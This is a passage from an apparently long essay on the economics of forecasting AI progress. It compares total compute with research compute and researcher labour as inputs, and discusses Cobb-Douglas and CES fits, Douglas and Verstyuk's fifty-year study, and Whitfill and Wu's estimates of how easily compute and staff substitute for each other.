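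log(output) = (*a* + *b* × log *c*) + *b*(1+*h*) × log *K*

A fit on total compute therefore has a slope of *b*(1+*h*) instead of *b*. With *b* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.2, the slope is 0.6. In the earlier made-up example, where the share rose from 50% to 72%, *h* was about 0.17, so the slope was 0.63 against total compute and 0.54 against R&D compute.

The share doesn't have to follow this formula exactly for the bias to arise. In a least-squares fit, the bias depends only on the average relationship between log *s* and log *K*, provided that other influences on output are unrelated to *K*. A longer series with the same drift would make the slope estimate more precise but leave the bias unchanged.

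The forecast goes wrong when the upward drift ends, as it must, since the share cannot exceed 100%. If the share starts at 40% and *h* is 0.2, it reaches 100% once total compute has grown 98-fold, which takes a little over four years if compute triples every year. After that, output grows 1.73-fold a year, but the fit on total compute predicts 1.93-fold. Five years after the drift ends, the forecast is 73% too high, and after ten years it is three times actual output.

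The share *s* can also fall as *K* grows, if a developer's products become popular and it devotes most of its new chips to users. With *h* at −0.2, a fit on total compute gives a slope of 0.4, and forecasts are too low once the share stabilises. A forecaster therefore has to know how the share has moved, because forecasts based on total compute can be too low as well as too high.

The US economy may have gone through a slow version of this. The share of American workers who were scientists or engineers in R&D roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) attribute more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to rising education and research intensity (researchers as a share of all workers). They expect growth to slow as these trends fade. Jones (2021) calculates that population growth, the only lasting source of growth in his model,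 accounts for about 20% of the total.

A forecaster who related American productivity to the size of the workforce would miss this slowdown. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, research effort grows 4.2% a year and the stock of ideas 1.61%, so the elasticity of ideas with respect to research effort is 0.38. Suppose, for illustration, that the workforce grew 1.5% a year. The forecaster would estimate an elasticity of 1.07 with respect to the workforce, and predict that ideas would keep growing 1.61% a year as long as the workforce kept growing at the same rate. But once researchers stopped rising as a share of workers, research effort would grow only 1.5% a year, and the stock of ideas only 0.57%.

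Researchers were still less than 1% of the American workforce in 1993, so their share could keep rising for a long time. An AI developer that already uses half its compute for research can at most double that share, so the rise can end much sooner in AI than in the wider economy.

### Matching the input to the output

The case for counting research effort is strongest when the output is knowledge itself. Even then, a level of knowledge depends on all the research done so far, while one year's research determines only how much that level rises. If λ is 1, the idea production function can be solved to give

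*A*^(1−φ) = constant + (1−φ) × θ × accumulated research effort

Once accumulated effort is large compared with the constant, each doubling of that effort doubles *A* 1/(1−φ) times. Forethought calls this number *r*. When φ is 0.5, *r* is 2.

If effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, current and accumulated effort grow at the same rate, so fitting progress to either gives the same slope. Their growth rates diverge when current effort stops growing. Suppose effort has doubled every year and reaches 8 units this year, which brings the accumulated total to 16. If effort then stays at 8, the total rises to 24, 32 and 40 over the next three years, growing by 50%, 33% and 25%. A forecaster who used current effort would predict that algorithmic progress stops immediately, whereas one who used accumulated effort would predict a gradual slowdown.

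The capability of the best model also depends on the compute used to train it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the effects of rapid AI progress, reports that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together, these increase "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, larger training runs account for nearly 60% of that growth. Fitting capability to research effort alone would attribute this contribution to research.

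*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same relationship using Epoch's capabilities index. Its estimate implies that a tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points, roughly what the best reasoning models have gained each year since late 2024. A tenfold improvement in algorithms has the same effect, but only if it is "scale-free", meaning it saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. If some methods work best in very large runs, measured algorithmic progress depends partly on the size of those runs.

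Neither output depends directly on the compute used to serve users. Serving another million people doesn't change a model's benchmark score, and their feedback and revenue affect later models only through research and training.

Deployment compute does belong in the fit if the output is the total amount of work AI systems do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure an AI company's capacity to run models by multiplying the quality of its algorithms by the compute it uses to run them. By that measure, a company with twice as many chips can do twice as much work, even if its algorithms don't improve.

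| Output | Inputs to count |
|---|---|
| New discoveries in one year | That year's research effort and existing knowledge |
| Algorithmic progress to date | Accumulated research effort |
| Capability of the best model | Accumulated research effort and the compute of its final training run |
| Total work done for users | Deployment compute and the quality of the models |

### When the records are poor

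The main practical objection to counting only research effort is that it is harder to measure than total compute. Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and ended up with only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Their headcounts mix researchers with operations and product staff. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

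Whitfill and Wu call this assumption a significant limitation. It makes their research series grow at exactly the same rate as their training series, so one cannot tell from the data whether companies shifted compute between the two. A measure of research effort built this way loses its main advantage over a broader total.

Incomplete records can also create false trends. Bloom and colleagues warn that their results would be misleading if they had missed more of the R&D in early years than in later ones, so they included companies that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's recorded R&D in 1971, and counting Intel alone would have made research effort appear to rise 347-fold instead of 18-fold. Measuring AI research by tracing only today's leading companies back to their first years could overstate its growth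 in the same way.

But the records don't have to be exact. If a forecaster always counts 70% of the true R&D compute, the missing 30% changes only the intercept. Random errors do flatten the slope, but usually only slightly when the input grows quickly. If R&D compute grows 3.6-fold a year for five years and each year's estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the fitted slope will be about 3% too low on average. A fit on total compute with *h* at 0.2 has a slope 20% too high, even if the figures for total compute are perfect. Rough estimates of the research share are therefore worth using, as long as their errors don't trend up or down over time.

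A forecaster who uses total compute because there are no good figures for *s* is still assuming that *s* was constant.

### Where research ends

Even with perfect records, people could disagree about what counts as research. The news report that Whitfill and Wu used put OpenAI's 2024 research compute at one-third of its training compute. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year, so the rest of that spending was about nine times as large as the spending on final runs. The two accounts probably define training differently. A large run that produces a model the company never releases can count as training in one and as an experiment in the other.

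AI systems that do research make the boundary harder to draw. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts "effective researchers" as the compute that runs AI systems, multiplied by an adjustment for their capability. The same chips and software can run a model for a customer or as a research assistant, so company records that separate only "training" from "inference" (running a finished model) will put some research in the wrong category. Counting all inference as research would be the opposite mistake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. That total indicates how much research AI systems might do if people directed them to it, but much of their work today is unrelated to research.

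Bloom and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by repeating their calculation with narrower and broader definitions of relevant R&D. Companies do many kinds of R&D, and the mix changes over time. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% in 2010. A narrow count, which used patents to estimate how much of each company's R&D was for semiconductors, rose 8-fold. The broadest count rose 26-fold. With either count, they concluded that constant progress had needed much more research.

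A forecaster needs both the size and the direction of the effect, and the choice of boundary changes the size more. Chip density doubled about 21.5 times over the period. Each doubling of research effort went with about 7.2 doublings of density by the narrow count and about 4.6 by the broad count. Forecasters should therefore report results for several boundaries. Total compute, the widest boundary, has the same problem, because someone still has to decide whether it covers a company, the industry or the world.

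### Parameters that depend on the proxy

Estimates of the idea production function depend on the measure of effort. Forethought's *r* changed when Forethought allowed for growing compute. Whitfill and Wu found an even larger effect when they estimated how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. The two were good substitutes in one version of their model, but in another, which measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, adding more of either helped little without more of the other.

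This is a good reason not to treat φ, λ or *r* as universal constants. An *r* estimated from headcounts doesn't apply to a forecast of R&D compute, just as a slope fitted to industry-wide compute doesn't apply to one company. An *r* from headcounts may still give good forecasts while researchers and their compute grow in the same proportions as before. It becomes unreliable when those proportions change, as they would in Forethought's scenario, where the number of AI researchers soars while hardware stays fixed.

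Some results are less sensitive to whether researchers are counted. Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out of their main forecast, in which halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by 50%. When they added researchers' labour and let it grow as before, the reduction was about 45%. Counting researchers would therefore change their forecast little, although this check relies on a rough calculation and on their assumption about how compute and labour combine.

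## Fifty years of AI output fitted to total computing power

Douglas and Verstyuk ran the longest test so far of total compute as an input to AI progress. They related five decades of AI output to the capacity of American computers and the number of American computer scientists. Their equation roughly reproduces the growth of AI papers and patents, but benchmark results have grown three to four times as fast as growth in compute alone would imply. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that a growing share of computing went to AI research, which would mean that total compute was the wrong input for those years.

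### Computers and computer scientists

The measure of compute, *K*, starts from what American companies spend on computers and peripheral equipment each year. Dividing that sum by the price of one FLOP/s (the capacity to do one arithmetic operation per second) gives *I*, the capacity they bought. Some of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, at a depreciation rate δ:

*K* this year = (1 − δ) × *K* last year + (1 − δ/2) × *I*

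New machines lose only half a year's depreciation because companies buy them throughout the year. If δ is 30%, last year's stock was 100, and companies buy 60 this year, the new stock is 70 + 51 = 121.

The prices come from a Wikipedia table of hardware costs, with gaps between entries interpolated. Almost all the growth in *K* comes from falling prices, since dollar spending rose far more slowly than prices fell. *K* therefore closely tracks Moore's law, doubling roughly every two years.

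Labour, *L*, is a headcount of computer scientists and systems analysts from US census data. It doesn't adjust for changes in skill, but Douglas and Verstyuk point out that these workers have earned a steady premium over the average wage since 1970. Their number grew faster than the American workforce, though much more slowly after 2000 than before.

### Papers, patents and benchmarks

Two of the six output series are yearly counts of AI papers and AI patents. The other four are levels: the rating of the best chess program, the best result on a standard image-classification test, the best result on a standard language-modelling test, and an index that combines thousands of benchmarks.

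The index uses Papers With Code, a public database of benchmark results, which held 8,858 usable task-dataset pairs. To calculate each day's growth, the index averages the improvements on previous records, giving more weight to benchmarks with more past results. It then multiplies this average by the number of records set that day and divides by the number of benchmarks added over the past year.

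Suppose researchers set two records on one day, a 10% improvement on a benchmark with 30 results and a 2% improvement on one with 10. The average, weighted by number of results, is 8%. If researchers added 400 benchmarks in the past year, the index rises by 8% × 2/400 = 0.04%. If they added only 200, the same two records raise it by 0.08%. The index therefore depends on how much the models improve, how many benchmarks people work on and how quickly they invent new ones. Researchers also choose their work partly to score well on benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that benchmarks therefore steer progress as well as measure it.

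Douglas and Verstyuk designed the index so that others could continue it indefinitely. Coursera reports that the index's source, Papers With Code, shut down in July 2025 but that its data remain public. Niels, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, has been rebuilding the site. He uses AI agents to extract results from papers and checks the results himself. A continued index could show a jump where the old records end and the new ones begin.

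### Why the weight on compute is 0.2

The equation that connects the inputs to each output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

where *Y* is the output and *A* is research productivity, which covers everything the two inputs leave out. Economists call this form a Cobb–Douglas production function. The exponents are the output elasticities.

The exponents come from payroll data for American research companies and a standard economic argument. Suppose 1% more computing raises a company's output, and therefore its earnings, by 0.2%. A company seeking profit keeps buying computers until the last 1% costs as much as it brings in. At that point, the company spends 20% of its earnings on computing and the remaining 80% on staff. Each input's share of spending in the accounts therefore gives its exponent, provided that companies choose their inputs well and pay competitive prices.

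In 2017, payroll was about 80% of value added (sales minus bought-in materials and services) in the US "scientific research and development services" industry. That leaves about 20% for capital, which here means computers. Capital's share in the whole US economy is about 45%.

Choosing the exponents that best fit the historical data instead can mislead, because managers react to productivity, a problem economists have known about since the 1940s. When research is going well, managers hire more people and buy more computers, and in a regression, progress that had another cause then looks like an effect of these inputs. *K* and *L* also rose together for most of the period, so a regression on so few data points could hardly separate their effects.

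The exponents come from elsewhere, so only the average of *A* is fitted to each output series. Changing that average moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope, so the slope is a prediction that could have been badly wrong.

### How close the fit is

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in log output that the equation accounts for. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the equation predicts no better than the series' average.

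| Output | R² | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.93 | 25 |
| Papers | 0.88 | 26 |
| Chess rating | 0.79 | 22 |
| Benchmark index | 0.73 | 14 |
| Language modelling | 0.71 | 9 |
| Image classification | 0.66 | 12 |

These figures look better than they are. Suppose that output and prediction both follow straight lines on a logarithmic scale, with slopes *b* and *m*. If the forecaster can adjust only the height of the prediction, then

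R² = 1 − (1 − *m*/*b*)²

A prediction that grows at half the right speed still has an R² of 0.75, slightly above the figure for the benchmark index. One that grows a third too fast has an R² of 0.89, about the figure for papers. Random scatter also lowers R², so the true errors in slope may be smaller, but the misses follow patterns that also suggest errors in slope. Papers and patents mostly lie above the prediction in the early decades and below it in the last one, so the prediction grows too fast for them. The benchmark measures show the reverse pattern, so it grows too slowly for them.

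The early decades also carry little weight. The data come once a decade before 2000 and once a year from 2000 to 2022, so only about three of the 26 points for papers are from before 2000. Douglas and Verstyuk remark that the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and interest in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, do not stand out as exceptions to their equation. But with one observation per decade, a slump of several years could easily fall between two observations.

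A more basic problem is that every series trends upward. Papers double about every ten years, or 7% a year, and any other quantity that grew 7% a year would have fitted them about as well, even if it had nothing to do with AI. The fit to *K* could easily be this kind of coincidence, because *K* follows the steady fall in hardware prices. A better test would be whether output responded when compute grew unusually fast or slowly. The paper doesn't test this, and it concedes that several decades of observations, each closely tied to the one before, are a small sample.

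### The five-to-one ratio

The paper's simplest result compares two doubling times. Compute doubles every two years, or 0.5 times a year. Multiplying by the weight of 0.2 gives

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 doublings of output a year,

or one doubling every ten years. This matches the growth of papers and patents, and it is why output grows only a fifth as fast as computing power.

The match is less exact than it looks because the calculation leaves out labour, which has four times the weight of compute. If the number of computer scientists had doubled every ten years, labour would have added 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 doublings of output a year, and output should have doubled about every five and a half years. The full equation includes labour, which probably explains why its predicted output grows faster than papers and patents did.

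For benchmarks, the error is in the other direction. A doubling time of 2.5 to 3 years means 0.33 to 0.4 doublings a year, so compute leaves 0.23 to 0.3 doublings a year unexplained. Part of this gap may come from the units. Doubling the number of papers has an obvious meaning, but benchmark scores can be scaled in several ways. When a model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, its errors halve, but its accuracy rises by less than 6%. Payroll data cannot show which of these changes should count as the output.

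### Did the research share rise?

Douglas and Verstyuk offer another explanation, a rising research share. As evidence, they cite the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, which was equivalent to 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

The rise from 3% to 18% is sixfold, or 2.6 doublings in 12 years. That is 0.22 doublings a year, which becomes 0.04 when multiplied by the weight of 0.2. Adding this to the original 0.1 shortens the predicted doubling time from ten years to seven, so most of the gap remains.

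Nvidia's revenue is a crude proxy for the research share. The company sells worldwide, while the investment figures are American, and many of its customers bought chips for video games. In 2010 hardly any of its revenue came from AI, so AI's share of computing probably rose more than sixfold. Revenue also doesn't reflect improvements in the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, or 1.2 doublings a year. If AI research used a constant share of that power, the growth would account for 0.24 doublings of output a year, closing about half the gap.

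The second piece of evidence is the compute used to train "milestone" models, which advanced the state of the art. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, collected 121 such models released between 1952 and 2022. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. The later rate is roughly two doublings a year, which multiplied by the weight of 0.2 gives 0.4 doublings of output a year, enough to explain the benchmarks.

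| Assumed growth of research compute | Doublings a year | Times 0.2 | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as US computing stock | 0.5 | 0.10 | 10 years |
| US stock plus rise in Nvidia's revenue share | 0.72 | 0.14 | 7 years |
| Same as installed Nvidia computing power | 1.2 | 0.24 | 4.2 years |
| Same as compute per milestone model | 2 | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| *Growth of benchmark results* | | *0.33–0.40* | *2.5–3 years* |

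This calculation shows that research compute could explain the benchmarks if it grew fast enough, but not that it grew that fast. Compute per milestone model measures a single training run, and a developer can enlarge its biggest run by running it for longer or by giving it chips that would otherwise have been used for many small experiments. The growth rate also varied among milestone models. Sevilla and colleagues identified a separate group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months, which gives an output doubling time of a little over four years.

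The size of the required shift is another reason for doubt. For the research share alone to close the gap, it would have had to double 1.2 to 1.5 times a year, which amounts to growth of between 16,000-fold and 260,000-fold from 2010 to 2022. If AI research used 5% of American computing in 2022, it would have used at most one part in 300,000 in 2010, which is very little for an established academic field.

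Growth in the share of computer scientists working on AI could have closed the same gap much more easily. The labour series covers all computer scientists, so it also assumes that this share stayed constant. Because labour has a weight of 0.8, an 11- to 23-fold rise in the share over the 12 years would have been enough. If many computer scientists moved into AI after 2010, the extra progress may have come mostly from them.

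Two of the output series also fit poorly with a late rise in the research share. On the paper's scale, chess ratings have doubled every 2.5 to 3 years since well before 2010, yet before 2010 compute per milestone model was growing only slightly faster than Moore's law. If research compute had doubled every six months from 2010, the number of papers published each year should have grown about 28-fold by 2022. If that number doubled every ten years, it would have grown only 2.3-fold. The paper acknowledges that faster growth in compute improves the fit for most outputs but not for the number of papers published.

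Larger models usually score better even without new ideas, so compute per milestone model may also correlate with benchmark results simply because developers were training larger models.

### A weight from another industry

The weight of 0.2 is the share of value added that didn't go to staff at American research companies in 2017, including laboratories in fields such as biology. That share also pays for buildings, laboratory equipment and profits, so Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that 0.2 could be an upper limit on the weight of computing. They also warn that capital's share may have been lower in earlier decades, in which case their predictions would rise too steeply for that period.

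For AI developers, a weight of 0.2 is more likely to be too low, because they spend so much on compute. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) instead uses a labour weight of 0.66 from the information and communication technology industry, which leaves 0.34 for capital. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.67 for compute at OpenAI. If compute doubles every two years, output doubles every six years with a weight of 0.34 and every three years with a weight of 0.67. The three-year doubling is close to the benchmark figure and doesn't require any rise in the research share.

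The gap between compute and benchmarks is therefore poor evidence about how the research share changed, because a larger weight would close it equally well. Besiroglu and colleagues avoided borrowing a weight by using their data on computer-vision models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* keeps the argument from cost shares but applies it to AI research's own spending, and notes that AI companies could publish the figures.

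AI researchers do not seem to think that labour matters four times as much as compute. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers to estimate how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if various inputs had been halved. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and put researcher effort among the inputs that mattered least. By contrast, with weights of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour, halving the number of researchers cuts output by 43%, while slowing the doubling of compute from two years to four cuts it by 29% after a decade. The survey is weak evidence because suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

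Douglas and Verstyuk cite scaling laws, which describe how a single model's performance improves with its training compute, in support of their weight of 0.2. The exponents in those laws usually lie between 0.05 and 0.15, which they consider remarkably close to 0.2. But doubling performance takes 32 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.2 and about 1,000 times as much with 0.1. In addition, scaling laws describe the gains from enlarging a model without changing the method, whereas the equation is meant to describe the discovery of better methods.

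### Other assumptions

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. The weight on compute depends on this assumption, because 0.2 is what remains after subtracting labour's 0.8 from 1. The idea production function that Whitfill and Wu use does not make this assumption, because its exponent λ can be below 1.

Douglas and Verstyuk's equation can account for existing knowledge only through *A*, which they treat as fluctuating around a fixed average. They admit that *A* may have grown exponentially. If it did, some of the growth they attribute to computers and people had other causes, such as better software tools or the accumulated results of earlier research.

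The inputs cover only the United States, but the databases of papers and patents cover the whole world. If the American share of AI research stayed constant, this mismatch would change only the average of *A*. But if other countries' share grew, output rose partly because of computers and researchers that *K* and *L* leave out.

### Later data

Douglas and Verstyuk's study has attracted little public discussion. IDEAS, a bibliographic database for economics, lists no revised or journal version and no works that cite it. Newer statistics bear on the study's assumption that AI's share of total computing power is constant. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American AI compute capacity more than tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. A stock that doubles every two years grows by only 41% a year, so AI's share of the total rose quickly unless the rest of American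 computing also sped up enormously.

However, AI's share of computing differs from the research share, and it may now be rising more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

Weights of 0.2 on research compute and 0.8 on the number of researchers may suit a count of papers, but they cannot apply to every measure of AI progress. METR's time horizons have doubled about every 89 days since 2024, or about four times a year. If research compute triples every year, a weight of 0.2 gives only 0.32 doublings of output a year. The number of researchers would have to grow 26-fold every year to account for the rest.

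### Whether AI's share of computing can be defined

Douglas and Verstyuk say an important open question is what fraction of total computing AI research really uses. In their supplement, they also doubt whether this fraction is well defined, since other computing research can benefit AI. For example, a team that writes faster software for weather simulations may also speed up AI training, and nobody can say exactly how much of that team's computing should count as AI research.

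With a weight of 0.2 on compute, a vague definition of AI research has little effect on predicted output. If two reasonable definitions differ threefold in the compute they include, predicted output differs by only 25%, because 3^0.2 is about 1.25. With a weight of 0.67, the broader definition would predict about twice as much output as the narrower one.

The low weight also makes the paper a poor test of whether to count total compute or research compute, since the two would have fitted its data almost equally well. Even a tenfold rise in the research share between 2010 and 2022 would have added only about 0.06 doublings of output a year, too little to stand out in series of 9 to 26 points.

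## Combining compute and researcher time in one input

Chip-hours and researchers' working days have no common unit, so a forecaster who wants to count both needs a formula that combines them into one index of research effort. The formula sets the weight on compute relative to researchers and how easily each can replace the other.

### The weight on compute

The Cobb–Douglas form that Douglas and Verstyuk used for AI output also works for research effort:

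*R* = *K*^*w* × *L*^(1−*w*)

Here *R* is research effort, *K* is R&D compute, *L* is researcher time and *w* is the weight on compute. A 1% rise in compute raises effort by *w*%. If compute grows fivefold in a year and researcher time doubles, effort grows by a factor of 5^*w* × 2^(1−*w*).

| Weight on compute | Growth of effort in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4-fold | 80-fold |
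| 0.45 | 3.0-fold | 250-fold |
| 0.67 | 3.7-fold | 690-fold |

Douglas and Verstyuk's payroll data gave the weight of 0.2, a recent analysis of Anthropic uses 0.45, and 0.67 is the estimate for OpenAI.

A heavier weight on compute doesn't by itself raise a forecast, because the slope fitted to past data is then lower. The forecasts differ once the mix of inputs changes. Suppose output has doubled every year, and the company then stops hiring while its compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The forecaster would predict that output will grow 1.3-fold a year with a weight of 0.2, and 1.8-fold with a weight of 0.67.

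The weights given to compute and researcher time don't affect the growth of combined effort if both inputs grow at the same rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that staff and experiment compute both roughly triple each year, so combined effort does too. But the staff estimates it cites range from twofold to threefold growth a year. At the lower end, staff would grow more slowly than compute, so the weights would matter.

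The paper sets each weight equal to that input's share of research spending, using the same argument as Douglas and Verstyuk. Even if a company chooses its inputs badly, these shares show what its managers believe each input is worth.

One can also calculate effort by adjusting total research spending for changes in prices. Suppose spending triples, two-thirds of it goes on compute and the rest on wages, compute becomes 30% cheaper, and wages rise by 10%. Effort then grows about 3.7-fold. This is difficult in practice because no standard price index suits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly and wages don't.

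### How easily one input replaces the other

Cobb–Douglas is one case of a more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form:

*R* = [*w* × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*w*) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how the best mix of inputs responds to prices. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. There are three limiting cases:

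- As σ approaches infinity, the inputs become perfect substitutes and *R* = *wK* + (1−*w*)*L*.
- When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas.
- As σ approaches zero, the inputs become perfect complements. Effort then equals whichever of *K* and *L* is smaller, so adding more of the other achieves nothing.

The table below shows how effort changes when researcher time grows and compute stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights.

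| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, adding labour alone can raise research output only up to a ceiling. The height of that ceiling varies enormously, so knowing that compute and labour are complements is not enough for a forecast.

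When both inputs grow, σ matters little at first. If compute grows fivefold and labour twofold in a year, effort grows 2.9-fold with σ at 0.5, 3.2-fold with σ at 1 and 3.5-fold if the inputs are perfect substitutes. After three years at these rates, effort has grown 15-fold, 32-fold and 67-fold respectively.

The weights can also change over time. In the same example with σ at 0.5, compute's elasticity falls from 50% to 29% after one year and 6% after three, because researchers become the scarce input. A forecaster who uses a constant weight therefore assumes either that σ is 1 or that the two inputs grow at the same rate.

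### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ because it could determine whether a "software-only intelligence explosion" is possible, the scenario that Forethought considered. The condition for such an explosion uses φ and λ from the idea production function:

- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, φ + (1−*w*)λ must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1.

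Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion. With φ at 0.5, λ at 0.8 and a compute weight of 0.67, an explosion happens only if σ is above 1.

They estimated σ from companies' responses to prices. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES formula implies

log(*K*/*L*) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

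so σ is the slope of a fit of compute per employee against relative prices. The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. For wages, Whitfill and Wu divided staff costs by headcount where they had financial statements, which was for DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI until 2018. They filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used, adjusted for their speed.

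Research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute. Each company's training compute for a year is estimated as the sum of the figures for its notable models that year, or as the previous year's total if it had no major release.

With this raw compute, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger proportion. Compute's share of spending therefore rose as its price fell, as one would expect if compute and staff were strong substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, the standard error rises to 0.66, but σ remains above 1.

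But researchers may need larger experiments as the best models grow. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a method's effect on a model a million times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute

Here *x* reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the frontier run is informative enough, *x* is 1,000.

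In this version σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. The result differs so much because, although each calculation became cheaper, frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment near their scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers could not easily do without such experiments.

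A serious weakness of the frontier-experiment version is that *E* never changes, because research compute is always a third of training compute. The data therefore contain no variation in the input whose effect Whitfill and Wu want to measure, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The R² of 0.98 is also high partly because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

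The paper's other checks give the following estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
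| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The "instrument" in the last row isolates changes in relative prices that the companies did not cause. Whitfill and Wu describe the results with different compute prices as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. The finding that raw compute and labour are strong substitutes therefore depends on the compute price used. The frontier-experiment estimates stay near or below zero, but they all rely on the same fixed ratio of one-third.

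Whitfill and Wu leave open which version is right. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct. They also warn that four companies over a few years make a small sample, that growth in training compute explains much of the variation, and that their model treats all employees as equally skilled. Both later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the findings inconclusive.

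The later paper suggests cheaper ways to learn more than another regression on public data would show. Companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose managers expect doubling the researchers to speed up progress by 15% and doubling the compute by 30%. Under Cobb–Douglas, doubling both should speed it up by about 50%. If managers expect much more than that, the inputs are complements. A randomised trial that gave teams different amounts of staff and compute would be more convincing but expensive.

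### Would a shortage of compute stop progress?

There is a good historical argument against a very low σ for raw compute. At the growth rate reported in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the compute used to train a milestone model rose about 40-million-fold between 2010 and 2022, while the number of researchers grew far less. If compute and researchers were strong complements, extra chips would have been nearly worthless without many more people to use them. Companies would then have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, but that share grew.

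This argument is weaker against the frontier-experiment version. If a company's compute and the size of its training runs both grow a thousandfold, it can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. Because that number may hardly have changed, we can learn little from history about what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold while the number of these experiments stayed fixed.

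People who doubt the bottleneck can reply that researchers choose the size of their experiments. With more labour, they could design each experiment more carefully, catch bugs before a large run and stop unpromising runs early. Whitfill and Wu assume that *x* is constant, but AI researchers who were better at extrapolating from small runs would raise it, which would have the same effect as more compute. A company could also stop enlarging its models for a while and look for ways to train equally capable ones with less compute, which would reduce the compute needed for each frontier-scale experiment.

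These replies make a σ near zero hard to believe over long periods, but they don't show that σ exceeds 1. If it is slightly below 1, the bottleneck appears late. With σ at 0.83 in the earlier table, a hundredfold increase in labour raises effort sixfold, compared with tenfold under Cobb–Douglas. The gap becomes very large only after much bigger increases in labour, as effort approaches its ceiling of 32. σ therefore matters much less for forecasting the next doubling or two of progress than for forecasting an explosion.

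A METR note (2026), which shares two authors with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is similarly cautious. According to the note, an acceleration might fizzle out because of shortages of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments, but there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of these.

### Returns above or below 1

The choice of inputs also affects *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality when accumulated research doubles. If software has improved at a steady rate, the idea production function implies that

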